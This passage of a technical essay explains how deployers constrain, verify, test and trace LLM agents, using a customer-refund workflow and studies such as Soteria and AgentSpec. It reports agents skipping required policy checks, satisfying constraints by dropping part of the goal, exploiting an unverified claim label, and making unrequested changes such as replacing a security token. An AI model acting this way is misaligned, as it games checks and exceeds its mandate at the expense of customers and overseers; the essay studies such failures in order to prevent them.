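| Fetch history | Refund not yet allowed | No email due | No refunds |
| Policy check finds the claim eligible | Refund allowed | No email due | No refunds |
| Refund | Holds | Email due | One refund |
| Second refund | Holds | Email due | Two refunds: **fails** |

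The checker can reject Plan B at the fourth event. It only has to track whether the policy check succeeded, whether an email is due and how many refunds there have been. The fault is realistic, because a payment can go through even when its confirmation gets lost. Someone who tried Plan B on a few ordinary tickets would probably miss it.

Plan A can pass the check and still handle claims badly. Customers whose claims fail still get no email, because no constraint requires one. The precedence rule ensures that a policy check comes before any refund, but the model can still get that check wrong. A plan that does nothing would also pass, since it never issues a refund.

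Constraints therefore need to be stated together with a goal, or a model may satisfy them by abandoning part of the job. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a case in which the user wanted two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. When a checking tool reported a collision, the models could send the trucks one after the other instead. The repaired plan was safe and passed the check, but it no longer did what the user had asked.

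### Goals, strategies and guardrails

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) describes a process mathematically by its rules, the agents who take part and a goal for each agent. A strategy specifies what an agent does next after every possible history, much like the policy π of a stepwise agent.

Their example is a claim for travel expenses. The traveller marks the claim as "customer-facing" or "internal". An expense handler assesses the paperwork for customer-facing claims, and a manager decides on internal ones. The traveller's goal is approval. What the traveller should do depends on who makes the decisions and what each agent assumes about the others, which gives three settings:

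- Under central control, one controller chooses everybody's strategy. It can send well-documented claims to the expense handler and the rest to the manager, and have the manager approve them all.
- With explicit assumptions, each agent chooses its own strategy and has a stated expectation of the others. If the traveller expects the manager to refuse everything, only the customer-facing route can guarantee approval.
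- With implicit assumptions, each agent expects only that the others will pursue their own goals as well as they can. A traveller with poor paperwork then picks the internal route, because the expense handler might simply refuse the claim.

The traveller doesn't consider whether the trip actually involved a customer in any of these settings. The process has no way to verify the label, and no rule requires it to be true. A software agent with the goal "get the claim approved" would be just as free to use a false label, unless someone noticed the gap and closed it.

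De Giacomo and colleagues then define four problems. *Realizability* is whether any strategy can guarantee the goals within the rules, whatever happens outside the agents' control. *Synthesis* is constructing such a strategy. *Model-checking* is checking whether every run that the allowed strategies could produce has a further property, such as eventually reaching a decision. *Guardrailing* is detecting the first action after which no allowed strategy could have produced the run.

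Guardrailing can catch a fault before the run ends. Suppose the refund system doesn't allow emails about closed tickets. If an agent pays the customer and then closes the ticket without sending the email the response rule requires, it breaks the rule as soon as the ticket closes, because it can no longer send the email.

In the worst case, the computing time for all four problems can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rules and goals, that is, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 for *n* = 3 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. Once software has built the monitor for guardrailing, however, checking a run takes a single pass over its events. The three refund rules would clearly take little time, but the paper contains only proofs and no experiments, so it doesn't show how long a typical set of business rules would take.

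### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

The easiest place to put a constraint is the prompt. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that this can never be enough, because a model samples its outputs from a probability distribution, including the outputs that decide the next step. A model told in its prompt to "check the policy before paying" will do so with some probability, while an `if` statement works the same way every time.

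If a model makes each of 50 decisions correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it makes all 50 correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A better model makes fewer errors, but its chance of a perfect run still falls as the run gets longer. Qi and colleagues conclude that when people know the structure of a workflow, they should write it as a program and call the model only for judgement. They accept that a model may direct open-ended work, such as research without fixed stages, better than a program can.

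The calculation is too pessimistic for some tasks, because an agent that forgets to search a folder can notice and search it later, though it can't always reverse a payment.

Qi and colleagues' own evidence is indirect. Their computer-operating agent, whose main loop is in code, completed 86.8% of the tasks in the OSWorld test set within 15 steps. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. But these are two different systems, and the scores measure task completion rather than how often the agents broke rules.

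He, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Soteria*, which describes a system that checks both plans and actions against formal rules. For comparison, they also ran agents that had the company's policy in their prompt but nothing to enforce it. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each kept to the rules in 58% of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini in 64% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 82%. On 114 retail tasks, the four models ranged from 86% to 90%. Developers have released stronger models since, and the study used low reasoning effort, so a prompt can probably achieve more today. Still, even the best of these models broke the rules in almost one airline task out of five, so putting a policy in the prompt did not reliably limit what the agents did.

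Code has the opposite weakness because it enforces exactly what its author wrote, which covers only the cases the author foresaw and could express. The line in Google's graph that looks for the letters "true" also finds them when the model answers "it is not true". A rule of one refund per ticket doesn't stop a customer from getting two refunds for the same kettle by opening two tickets. "Be generous to loyal customers" cannot become code until someone decides which customers are loyal and how much to give them.

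It took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three test sets to turn the policies into formulas, with a model writing first drafts and people checking them. The sets needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The formulas covered only rules about actions that change something and appear in the record of tool calls, so they could not cover a rule about what the agent may promise a customer in conversation. While auditing the results, the team also corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones. A deployer would be making those corrections after the agent had acted on real customers.

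A model can write the rules as well as the plan, but that brings back some of the uncertainty. In *RunAgent* (2026), a model derives constraints from each task, and the system checks every step against the relevant ones. If a step fails too many times, the system falls back on an ordinary model response to let the plan finish, so it stops enforcing the constraints where they are hardest to satisfy.

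### Checking a generated script

With a generated script, the deployer can run checks before any money moves. Most of them are ordinary programming tools. Applied to the recall script, which checks two hundred tickets and refunds the eligible ones, they would catch different faults:

| Check | How it works | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Syntax | Parses the script without running it | A missing bracket | Anything wrong in a well-formed script |
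| Types and schemas | Compares the data with its declared form | `c.eligble` in place of `c.eligible` | A wrong verdict in the right form |
| Static analysis | Follows the possible paths through the code | A refund stage that some path reaches without a policy check | Anything a subagent does on its own initiative |
| Permitted tools | Compares the tools with an approved list | A tool that deletes customer accounts | A wrong use of an approved tool |
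| Dry run | Runs the script with fake tools and invented results | Two refunds for a ticket that appears twice | Faults on paths the invented results don't reach |

The misspelling would not stop the script, because JavaScript does not treat a missing field as an error. The script would drop every ticket from the list of refunds due, pay nobody and finish normally. A type checker that has a definition of the verdict's fields finds the mistake before the run.

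The recall script actually has the last fault in the table. If the first subagent lists a ticket twice, the script starts two subagents to refund it. They may work at the same time, so one might not see that the other has paid. A dry run reveals the problem only if someone thinks to include a repeated ticket number. One line of code that removes duplicates fixes it.

Static analysis is weaker here than in ordinary software because the important instructions are in English. An analysis tool treats "Refund ticket 1042, email the customer and close the ticket" as text to pass to a subagent. Limiting the permitted tools can make up for some of this. The subagents that check claims need to read tickets, purchase histories and the policy, but they don't need the refund tool. If the runtime lets the deployer set the tools for each stage, the deployer can withhold the refund tool from the checking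 stage. A manipulative complaint then can't cause a refund during that stage, though it could still persuade a subagent to answer "eligible".

### Why the language of the plan matters

Even for code with no English in it, nobody can build a perfect checker. Suppose that someone had a program that could take any script and always answer correctly whether it will issue a refund without a policy check. Take any other program P, with no refunds in it, and write this script:

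```text
run P
issue a refund
```

The script issues an unchecked refund if P finishes, and doesn't if P runs forever. The perfect checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes. But P could be any program, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can determine whether every other program finishes. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

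A checker for arbitrary scripts therefore has to reject some good ones, miss some bad ones or sometimes give no answer. The alternative is to restrict the language the model uses to write plans. If a plan has a finite number of steps and can't return to an earlier one, it always ends, and software can reason about every path. Ten yes-or-no branches in a row produce 1,024 paths, so checkers avoid going through them one at a time.

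*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a small language of this kind at PayPal. It has branches and a loop over the items in a list, but no loop that continues until some condition holds. Before a workflow runs, the compiler looks for steps that no path reaches, variables without a value and steps that depend on each other in a circle. These checks find faults in how a workflow is constructed, but they would not detect that it issues a refund without a policy check.

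Soteria checks for that kind of fault. The model must write its plan as a set of states with conditions for moving between them, without cycles. In He and colleagues' main example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The airline's policy requires the agent to confirm first that the customer has not flown any part of it. The model's plan looks up the reservation, works out its age, and cancels it if it is no more than 24 hours old, without checking whether the customer has flown.

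Soteria translates the plan and the rules into input for Dafny, a program for proving statements about code. The translation adds an imaginary log of the tool calls on each path, with their order, inputs and results. At the end of every path, Dafny has to prove that each cancellation in the log comes after a flight check on the same reservation with the result "not flown". The log for the path that cancels contains no flight check, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the broken rule to the model, which tries again, with up to eight retries. Dafny also has to prove that each tool call meets the tool's stated requirements and that the plan can't get stuck before it finishes.

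The proof assumes that the tools work as described. If the flight check returns yesterday's data, Soteria may approve a plan that cancels a reservation the customer used this morning. Dafny may also fail to reach an answer. Without cycles, a plan cannot repeat a search until it finds the order.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), however, argues that static analysis works only on finite graphs specified in advance, and cannot verify plans that a system generates during the run in response to what it finds. Soteria partly avoids this limit by having the model write a new finite plan after each customer message. This planning is expensive. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the agent with no safeguards.

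The survey warns that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it, so asking the model to check its own plan would take less work but might not catch the problem. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found little evidence that clever prompts or agent designs make models competent planners. It describes checking their plans against a formal model of the available actions as established practice.

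### How many faulty plans the check stops

He and colleagues counted how many plans passed Soteria's check, using GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks. When the model had to write each plan from scratch, 23.3% passed at the first attempt, and 38 of 60 passed in the end. When it could also use a library of verified procedures for standard jobs, such as cancelling a reservation or making a refund, 48.5% passed at the first attempt and 65 of 68 in the end. So plans passed much more often when the model could assemble them from small workflows that existed before the request.

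The check rejected between half and three quarters of the first drafts. That count includes plans that Soteria rejected for errors in form, so not all of them would have done harm. With the library, most of the remaining failures were errors in form.

The effect on what the agents went on to do was much smaller. Adding Soteria's parts one at a time gave these numbers of rule violations on the 50 airline tasks:

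| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Plan without a check | 13 | 27 |
| Plan with a check | 10 | 24 |
| Plan with a check and a library of procedures | 12 | 22 |
| The same, plus a check on every action | 0 | 0 |

Checking the plan prevented only three violations for each model, probably mainly because the plan does not control the agent. In Soteria's usual mode, a model carries out the plan by choosing one tool call at a time. It is given the remaining steps but doesn't have to follow them. Also, if no plan passes within the retries, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one.

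Soteria has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and permits only the steps in them. This can block harmless actions. If a customer cancels one reservation and asks about another, strict mode blocks looking up the second reservation unless the plan includes that step.

An ordinary program executes a generated script in Claude Code or Copilot, so if the script passes a check on the order of its stages, the stages will run in that order. Checking the script should therefore prevent more violations than checking the plan did in Soteria, although He and colleagues did not test this. The subagents would still make their own choices within each stage.

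Soteria blocks actions using the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations, so the zeros in the bottom row are less impressive than they look. It matters more whether the agents could still do their work. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% without a violation when using Soteria, compared with 56% for the best competing safeguard. On a harder set of 43 long tasks with files and documents, the same model completed 30.2% with no safeguards, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6%. The rules made some tasks harder to finish, but the agent finished more tasks without breaking a rule.

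A check can also be too strict to be useful, since rejecting every plan doesn't show which ones are faulty. In a small pilot study, *VReAct* (2026), a model judged plans before they ran and rejected all five that it saw. The rejections happened to do no harm, because across the whole study only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one.

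### Checking each action as it comes

A stepwise agent has no binding plan to check, so the deployer has to enforce constraints as the agent acts. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for this, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before any bank transfer (the trigger), if the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the system asks the user to confirm (the response). A response can also stop the run, carry out a different action or tell the model to reconsider.

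The AgentSpec paper reports catching over 90% of unsafe executions in a test of 750 risky requests, of 25 kinds, given to an agent that writes and runs code. In the detailed results, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts (79%). The share rises to 91% without two kinds of fault that, on inspection, the agent's code did not contain. Reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

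The team wrote the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so these figures show how well the rules work when their authors know the risks in advance. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the examples, they caught 87% of the risky code. Some of those rules were too narrow; a rule to protect configuration files, for instance, might cover only the files named in its examples. Others were too broad. One rule for an agent directing a robot was meant to prevent dangerous spills but banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant.

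With human-written rules, the robot's agent completed none of the hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe ones fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the rules' conditions added almost no delay, about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds, and about 1 millisecond for the robot's agent. The wait is much longer if the response is to ask a person or consult the model again.

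Checking each action in isolation can't enforce any of the three refund constraints. A $40 refund looks the same whether it comes before or after the policy check, and whether it is the first or the second. A missing email leaves no action to block. Checking actions one at a time also can't stop a hundred small refunds that are each within the limit, which is why deployers also cap totals.

AgentSpec allows for some of this. Its conditions can examine earlier steps, and a rule can apply when the agent tries to finish, so it can check then whether an email is still due. But the language has no words for "before" or "after", so a programmer has to write that logic separately for each rule. He and colleagues tested AgentSpec among the competing safeguards, and agents using it followed all the rules in 46.5% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model and the test set.

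Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), has rules about sequences built into its language. While the model writes a tool call, a logic solver steers it towards one that the rules allow. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, this raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed more tasks, 70.6% compared with 66.1%, because it got an acceptable alternative where other systems would only have blocked the call. The paper proves that every run either follows the rules or ends in an error. A rule can depend on what earlier tool calls returned, but not on what the current one will return.

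A check at the moment of action can also come too late. Suppose the payment system accepts refunds only on open tickets, and the agent closes the ticket before paying the refund. No rule forbids closing a ticket, so the monitor allows it, and the refund becomes impossible. A check on the complete plan would have found the problem before the run started.

The natural place for a monitor that enforces a rule about money is directly in front of the payment tool, where it can check every refund request, whether from a script, a subagent or a stepwise agent. The monitor needs a single record of earlier payments by all of them. Otherwise, if two subagents had the same ticket, each one's refund would look like the first.

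## Testing when the path changes from run to run

Google's refund graph has two paths, so a tester can cover both with one claim that qualifies and one that doesn't. If the tester replaces the models and the payment system with stand-ins that always give the same answers, both tests will give the same result every time, and the tester has to rerun them only when someone changes the code. The real model that judges complaints is less predictable, but its answers can't add paths to the graph, and the tester can examine it separately using a few hundred complaints with known verdicts.

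With a stepwise agent, the tester loses both advantages. The tester can't know which of the 3,125 possible sequences of five tool calls will come up, and a passed test shows only that the agent succeeded once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in conventional software, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change in between. Programmers usually regard flakiness as a nuisance and rerun the test, but an agent's results also vary from run to run when customers use it.

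A generated script is in between software written in advance and a workflow that chooses each step as it runs. A tester can list the script's branches and try them with fake tools, and the results hold for as long as the company uses that script. But the next request produces a new script, which has to be tested from the start.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

Since one pass proves so little, testers run the same task several times and count. Two measures are common. *pass^k* is the probability that all of *k* attempts succeed, and *pass@k* is the probability that at least one does. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

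pass^k = *p*ᵏ  and  pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, pass^10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, while pass@10 is almost 100%. A programmer who can try ten versions of some code and keep one that works can use pass@k, but a company that issues refunds needs pass^k because each payment has to be right the first time.

Showing that failures are rare takes many runs. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A tester who sees no failures in about 300 runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total to make the same claim. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

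This arithmetic assumes independent runs, but real failures cluster. An agent might handle nearly every refund and always fail on claims in Portuguese. Three agents with the same 95% average can behave quite differently when each request runs ten times:

| Agent | pass^10 | pass@10 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Succeeds 95% of the time on every request | 60% | Almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of requests, and half the time on the rest | 90% | Almost 100% |
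| Always succeeds on 95% of requests, and never on the rest | 95% | 95% |

The third agent is the easiest to manage, because the deployer can find the requests that fail and send them to a person. But if requests from ten different customers arrive at random, the chance that all ten go well is about 60% with any of the three agents.

Clustering also weakens the 300-run rule. Suppose a tester picks 30 requests and runs each ten times. If the result depends entirely on the request, those 300 runs amount to only 30 independent observations, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 10%. Using 300 different requests from the mix that customers send would be better. Even then, runs from a single afternoon share one version of the model and one state of the payment system, so they can't reveal a fault that will affect every run after either one changes.

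Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found that successes clustered strongly on particular tasks in OSWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated desktop computer. An agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% every time. About 42% of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others, with the same model and request. In a set of three runs, the agent's average success rate was 57.6%. It completed 45.4% of the tasks all three times, compared with the 19% expected if all tasks had been equally hard.

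### Ten instances of the same job

A company may care less about repeating one request than about handling every request of the same type. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, measured this on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests and equipment orders. The test covered 33 types of task, such as ordering a device or filtering a list. Each type had ten instances with different records and details, and each instance ran once.

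*k* here counts different instances of a task type, not repeated runs of the same request. A pass^10 of 40% means the agent handled all ten instances for 40% of the task types. The figures don't show whether it would get the same result if it ran the same instance twice.

Bechard and colleagues compared a "tool-use agent", which chose from 83 ready-made tools, with a "terminal agent", which wrote its own commands to the platform.

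| Model | Tool-use: success rate | pass^10 | pass@10 | Terminal: success rate | pass^10 | pass@10 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8 | 0 | 42.4 | 73.3 | 9.1 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1 | 0 | 54.5 | 78.7 | 40.6 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.5 | 0 | 33.3 | 77.0 | 45.5 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2 | 0 | 42.4 | 78.5 | 33.3 | 97.0 |

The tool-use agent didn't master any type of task with any of the four models, although it completed at least one instance of 33% to 55% of the types. Much of this was due to the tools. For 210 of the 330 tasks, including every equipment order, the agent lacked a tool it needed. On the other 120, it still succeeded only 24% to 39% of the time, partly because the tools let it fill in only some of the fields.

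The terminal agent's results are more useful to a company deploying it. Its average success rate was between 73% and 79% with all four models, but the share of task types in which it completed all ten instances ranged from 9% to 46%. With Sonnet, failures were spread across nearly all the types, so a company could leave few of them unsupervised. With GPT-5.4, failures were more concentrated, and a company could hand over almost half the types with some confidence. Ten instances is a small sample, so a type with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of several percent.

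### How often the path changes

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had agents answer each of 200 HotpotQA questions ten times with each of four models, for 8,000 runs in all. The agents could search, open a document or give an answer. Over ten runs of the same question, they took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B.

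Accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model, on questions with at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% on questions with four or more. Hard questions could explain much of this difference, since they lead to both more sequences and more mistakes. When Mehta looked only at easy questions, the gap shrank to 7 to 17 percentage points for three of the models and disappeared for Claude.

Consistency can also hide mistakes. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, an agent took the same one or two paths every time and usually got the answer wrong, though some of these answers were correct but in a form that the automatic marking rejected. Such questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so repeated runs reveal a smaller share of a more consistent model's errors.

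Mehta also had the agents answer only when three runs agreed. With three of the models, this raised accuracy to 87% or 88%, but the agents answered only 54% to 62% of the questions, and each question cost three times as much. A deployer could likewise run the decision on a refund claim three times, but not the payment itself.

Counting distinct sequences is a crude measure because, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out, one extra action makes an otherwise identical sequence count as different. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) instead measured how similar the sequences were. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the inputs to the tools. Where the order was most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with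 61.2% elsewhere, but consistency of the inputs didn't predict success.

Yagubyan concludes that variation in the inputs is harmless. That is plausible for the wording of a search, but less so for the amount of a refund, which is also an input. The scoring also partly creates the link between tool order and success, because a run counted as correct only if it used all the required tools. The study is small, and both it and Mehta's used models that companies have since replaced.

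### When someone rewords the request

In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that writes a workflow for each request writes the same one when the wording changes. They took 1,255 tasks in programming, mathematics and reading, and made five variants of each by paraphrasing it, adding compatible requirements, or randomly changing words while keeping the essential ones.

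To compare two workflows, they match steps that mean the same thing, then find the largest group of matched steps that come in the same order in both. If that group has *l* steps, and the workflows have *a* and *b* steps, the first score works out as

2*l* / (*a* + *b*)

A second score compares which steps depend on which others, directly or through steps in between. Both scores are 1 for identical workflows.

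The scores measure how much a workflow changes, but not how much the change matters. A refund workflow might have five steps in a row: fetch the history, check the policy, pay, email, and close the ticket. If a rewording makes the model swap the last two steps, the scores are 0.80 and 0.90. If it makes the model skip the policy check, they are 0.89 and 0.75. The averages, 0.85 and 0.82, are nearly the same, although only the second change could give money to people who don't qualify.

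These are the average scores for ScoreFlow, which writes a workflow for each question, and for RobustFlow, the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose:

| Change to the request | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Added requirements | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Light random changes | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Heavy random changes | 0.49 | 0.72 |

ScoreFlow's score of 0.81 for unchanged requests is perhaps the most surprising. Xu and colleagues had set the models to choose the most probable word every time, and the workflows still differed. Paraphrasing lowered the score by only another 0.08. (AFlow's task-level search scored just 0.60 without any change, but a company can run it once and keep the result.)

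RobustFlow trains the model that writes the workflows. First, the model learns to produce the same workflow for every variant of a request. Then it writes several candidates for each group of variants, and the training favours the one that works best, or the most frequent one if there is a tie.

The model trained with this remedy solved 81.9% of a set of short programming problems, while a version trained only for good results solved 86.8%. The remedy also requires a model that the deployer can train, which rules out most commercial ones. A less demanding option would be to have a model rewrite each request in a standard form before planning starts, though the rewriting could lose something the customer said.

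### Where the variation comes from

A model usually picks each word at random, favoring more likely words. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Mehta tested a temperature of zero on 20 questions, with five runs each. Claude and Gemini followed a single path on every question, but GPT-5 averaged 1.4 paths per question and Llama 2.3. The setting made some agents more repeatable, but accuracy hardly changed for any of them.

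Runs can still differ at temperature zero because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, and a different word early in the run can lead to a different tool call.

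Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both causes of variation for three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using software that gives the same result however many requests are processed together. The share of desktop tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% with one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% with another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% with the third. All three models still completed some tasks on one run and failed them on another. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop environment, such as a window loading a moment later.

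Another test deliberately varied the environment in cosmetic ways that didn't affect the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. For GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Clearer instructions helped more. When the team rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, GPT-5's share rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The team used the grading scripts to write these instructions, so the agent got information that an ordinary user might not think to provide. Still, some of what looks like randomness comes from the agent interpreting an unclear request differently each time.

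Updates to the model are harder to control, because the provider may make them without notice. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right team on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update. A deployer could see such a drop without having changed its own code. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, requesting one delays the change until the provider retires that version.

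### A procedure for testing

The test should check the result instead of comparing the path with an expected one. After each run of the refund agent, the payment system should show exactly one refund, for the right amount and to the right customer, along with an email in the mailbox, a closed ticket and no other changes.

It is easy to forget to check for changes the task didn't request. Bechard and colleagues' checks looked for the requested record, so one agent passed after creating it twice. Another task asked only for a security token (a kind of password), but agents using three of the four models tried to replace the token. Checks like these require a test copy of every system involved, which the tester can reset after each run, and someone has to write the checks for each kind of task.

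The next step is to vary the requests systematically. In *property-based testing*, a program generates many inputs and checks that a condition, such as "never more than one refund", holds for all of them. *Metamorphic testing* changes an input in a way that should have a known effect. For example, rewording a complaint shouldn't change the verdict, but moving the purchase date past the limit should. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also change the surroundings, using different date formats, reordered data and tools that time out. They divide the accuracy with each change by the accuracy without it.

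Testing twenty kinds of claim in five wordings under three conditions takes 300 runs, even without repeating any. A model can write the rewordings, but somebody should check that they still mean the same thing. That check took five people two months for Xu and colleagues' 1,255 tasks.

Repeated runs then show which requests give unstable results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly, and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts. Without a minimum, testers may be tempted to rerun a failed test until it passes. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will pass 99.75% of tests that allow one retry, so the retry hides 19 out of 20 failures.

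The cost of 300 runs varies widely. It would be about $5 at the average cost per run of the agent in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. On ServiceNow, it would be about $30 for the terminal agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but about $1,350 for an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to click through web pages. Bechard and colleagues spent about $8,650 to run their whole set of tasks once with every model and type of agent, and decided against running it ten times.

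The deployer should rerun the whole set whenever the model changes, and on a schedule in case it changes without notice. About 50 runs of each version would probably reveal a drop from 93% to 71%. The tester would need about 1,350 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 93% to 90%. In Mehta's data, comparing the four models on only one run per question put them in the wrong order 29% of the time.

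Using the same tasks for both versions makes the comparison sharper. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks that went from unreliable to reliable (*b*) and those that went the other way (*c*), where a reliable task is one that succeeds on every run. They then calculate

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If changing the model made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than about one time in 20. If a new model fixes 12 tasks and breaks 30, the value is 7.7, so the deployer should look at the 30 broken tasks before switching. These failures might not show in the average alone, especially if the new model also does better on tasks that neither version completes every time.

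These tests still miss requests that nobody thought to include and failures too rare to show up in the number of runs. Each run also starts fresh, but agents that save notes for later tasks, as some of Bechard and colleagues' did, may behave differently after a hundred customers than after one. A tester would therefore have to try different orders of tasks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* finds no comprehensive method yet for handling variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and surroundings together.

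### Whether the path matters if the result is right

If an agent finds the right file, few people care in which order it searched the folders. Some evidence supports this indifference to the path. In Xu and colleagues' programming test, the version that solved the most problems also produced the least consistent workflows. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that two agents resolved similar shares of software tasks even though one behaved more than ten times as consistently across tasks. Rabanser and colleagues include the path in their measure of reliability but accept leaving it out for open-ended creative work.

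The argument depends on the test checking everything that matters about the result. An agent that skips the policy check and pays a customer who happens to qualify has produced the right result. If nearly all the test claims qualify, the agent will pass the test nearly every time. Adding more claims that don't qualify would expose the skipped check, which is one reason to vary the inputs. But some rules require a step whatever the result. Before cancelling a reservation, for example, an airline's agent has to confirm that the customer hasn't flown. If the agent skips that step and the customer hadn't flown, a test of the final state can't detect the breach.

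Rabanser and colleagues add that varied paths make it harder to audit compliance and change how an agent can fail. A varied path can also take longer and cost more. When Mehta's Llama agent repeated the same software repair, the number of steps it took typically varied by about 69% of the average. Such variation makes it hard to promise a customer an answer within the hour.

A tester can therefore check only the parts of the path that a rule covers. For refunds, that means checking the trace of every test run against the three refund constraints. The test can allow the agent to read the complaint either before or after fetching the purchase history.

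## Recording a run and finding where it went wrong

An operator can monitor Google's refund graph by tracking three numbers for each named step: how many tickets reach it, how long it takes and how often it fails. If the policy check usually takes four seconds and one morning takes forty, the operator knows which step to investigate. The operator can also compare counts between steps. The graph issues one refund for every claim it finds eligible, so 500 eligible claims and 480 refunds mean 20 customers are still waiting for their money.

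Now suppose that the stepwise agent has handled five tickets:

| Run | Steps in order |
| :- | :- |
| A | history, policy, refund, email, close |
| B | history, policy, refund, email, close |
| C | history, history, policy, refund, email, close |
| D | history, refund, policy, email, close |
| E | history, policy, close |

In run C, the first search found no purchase, so the agent tried the customer's other email address. In run D, it paid before checking the policy, and the customer turned out to qualify. In run E, the claim failed.

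Step 3 was a refund in runs A and B, a policy check in C and D, and the closing of the ticket in E. An average time for "step 3" would mix these three actions, and nobody could act on an alert about it. Alerts for each tool still work, because a failed payment means the same thing wherever it occurs in a run. Totals are less useful. The five runs contain four eligible claims, four refunds and four emails, as they should, but run D broke the rule that the policy check comes first, which the operator can see only in that run's record.

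### What to record

For a fixed workflow, the ticket's data and the code version explain most of what happened. A workflow composed at run time has no code that stays the same between runs, so the record has to contain more.

| Record | What it helps to settle after a wrong refund |
| :- | :- |
| The request | What the customer actually asked for |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether either had changed since the last good run |
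| The plan, if there was one | Whether the fault was already in the plan |
| Each tool call, with inputs and results | Whether the agent looked up the wrong customer or the database returned the wrong one |
| The permissions in force | Whether the agent should have been able to pay that amount |
| The outcome | Whether the money arrived |

Ge and colleagues recount that users of Anthropic's research feature, in which a lead agent sends subagents to search, complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Without a record of the runs, the developers couldn't tell whether the agents had written poor queries, picked poor sources or run into failing tools. They could locate the failures only after they added tracing to the live service.

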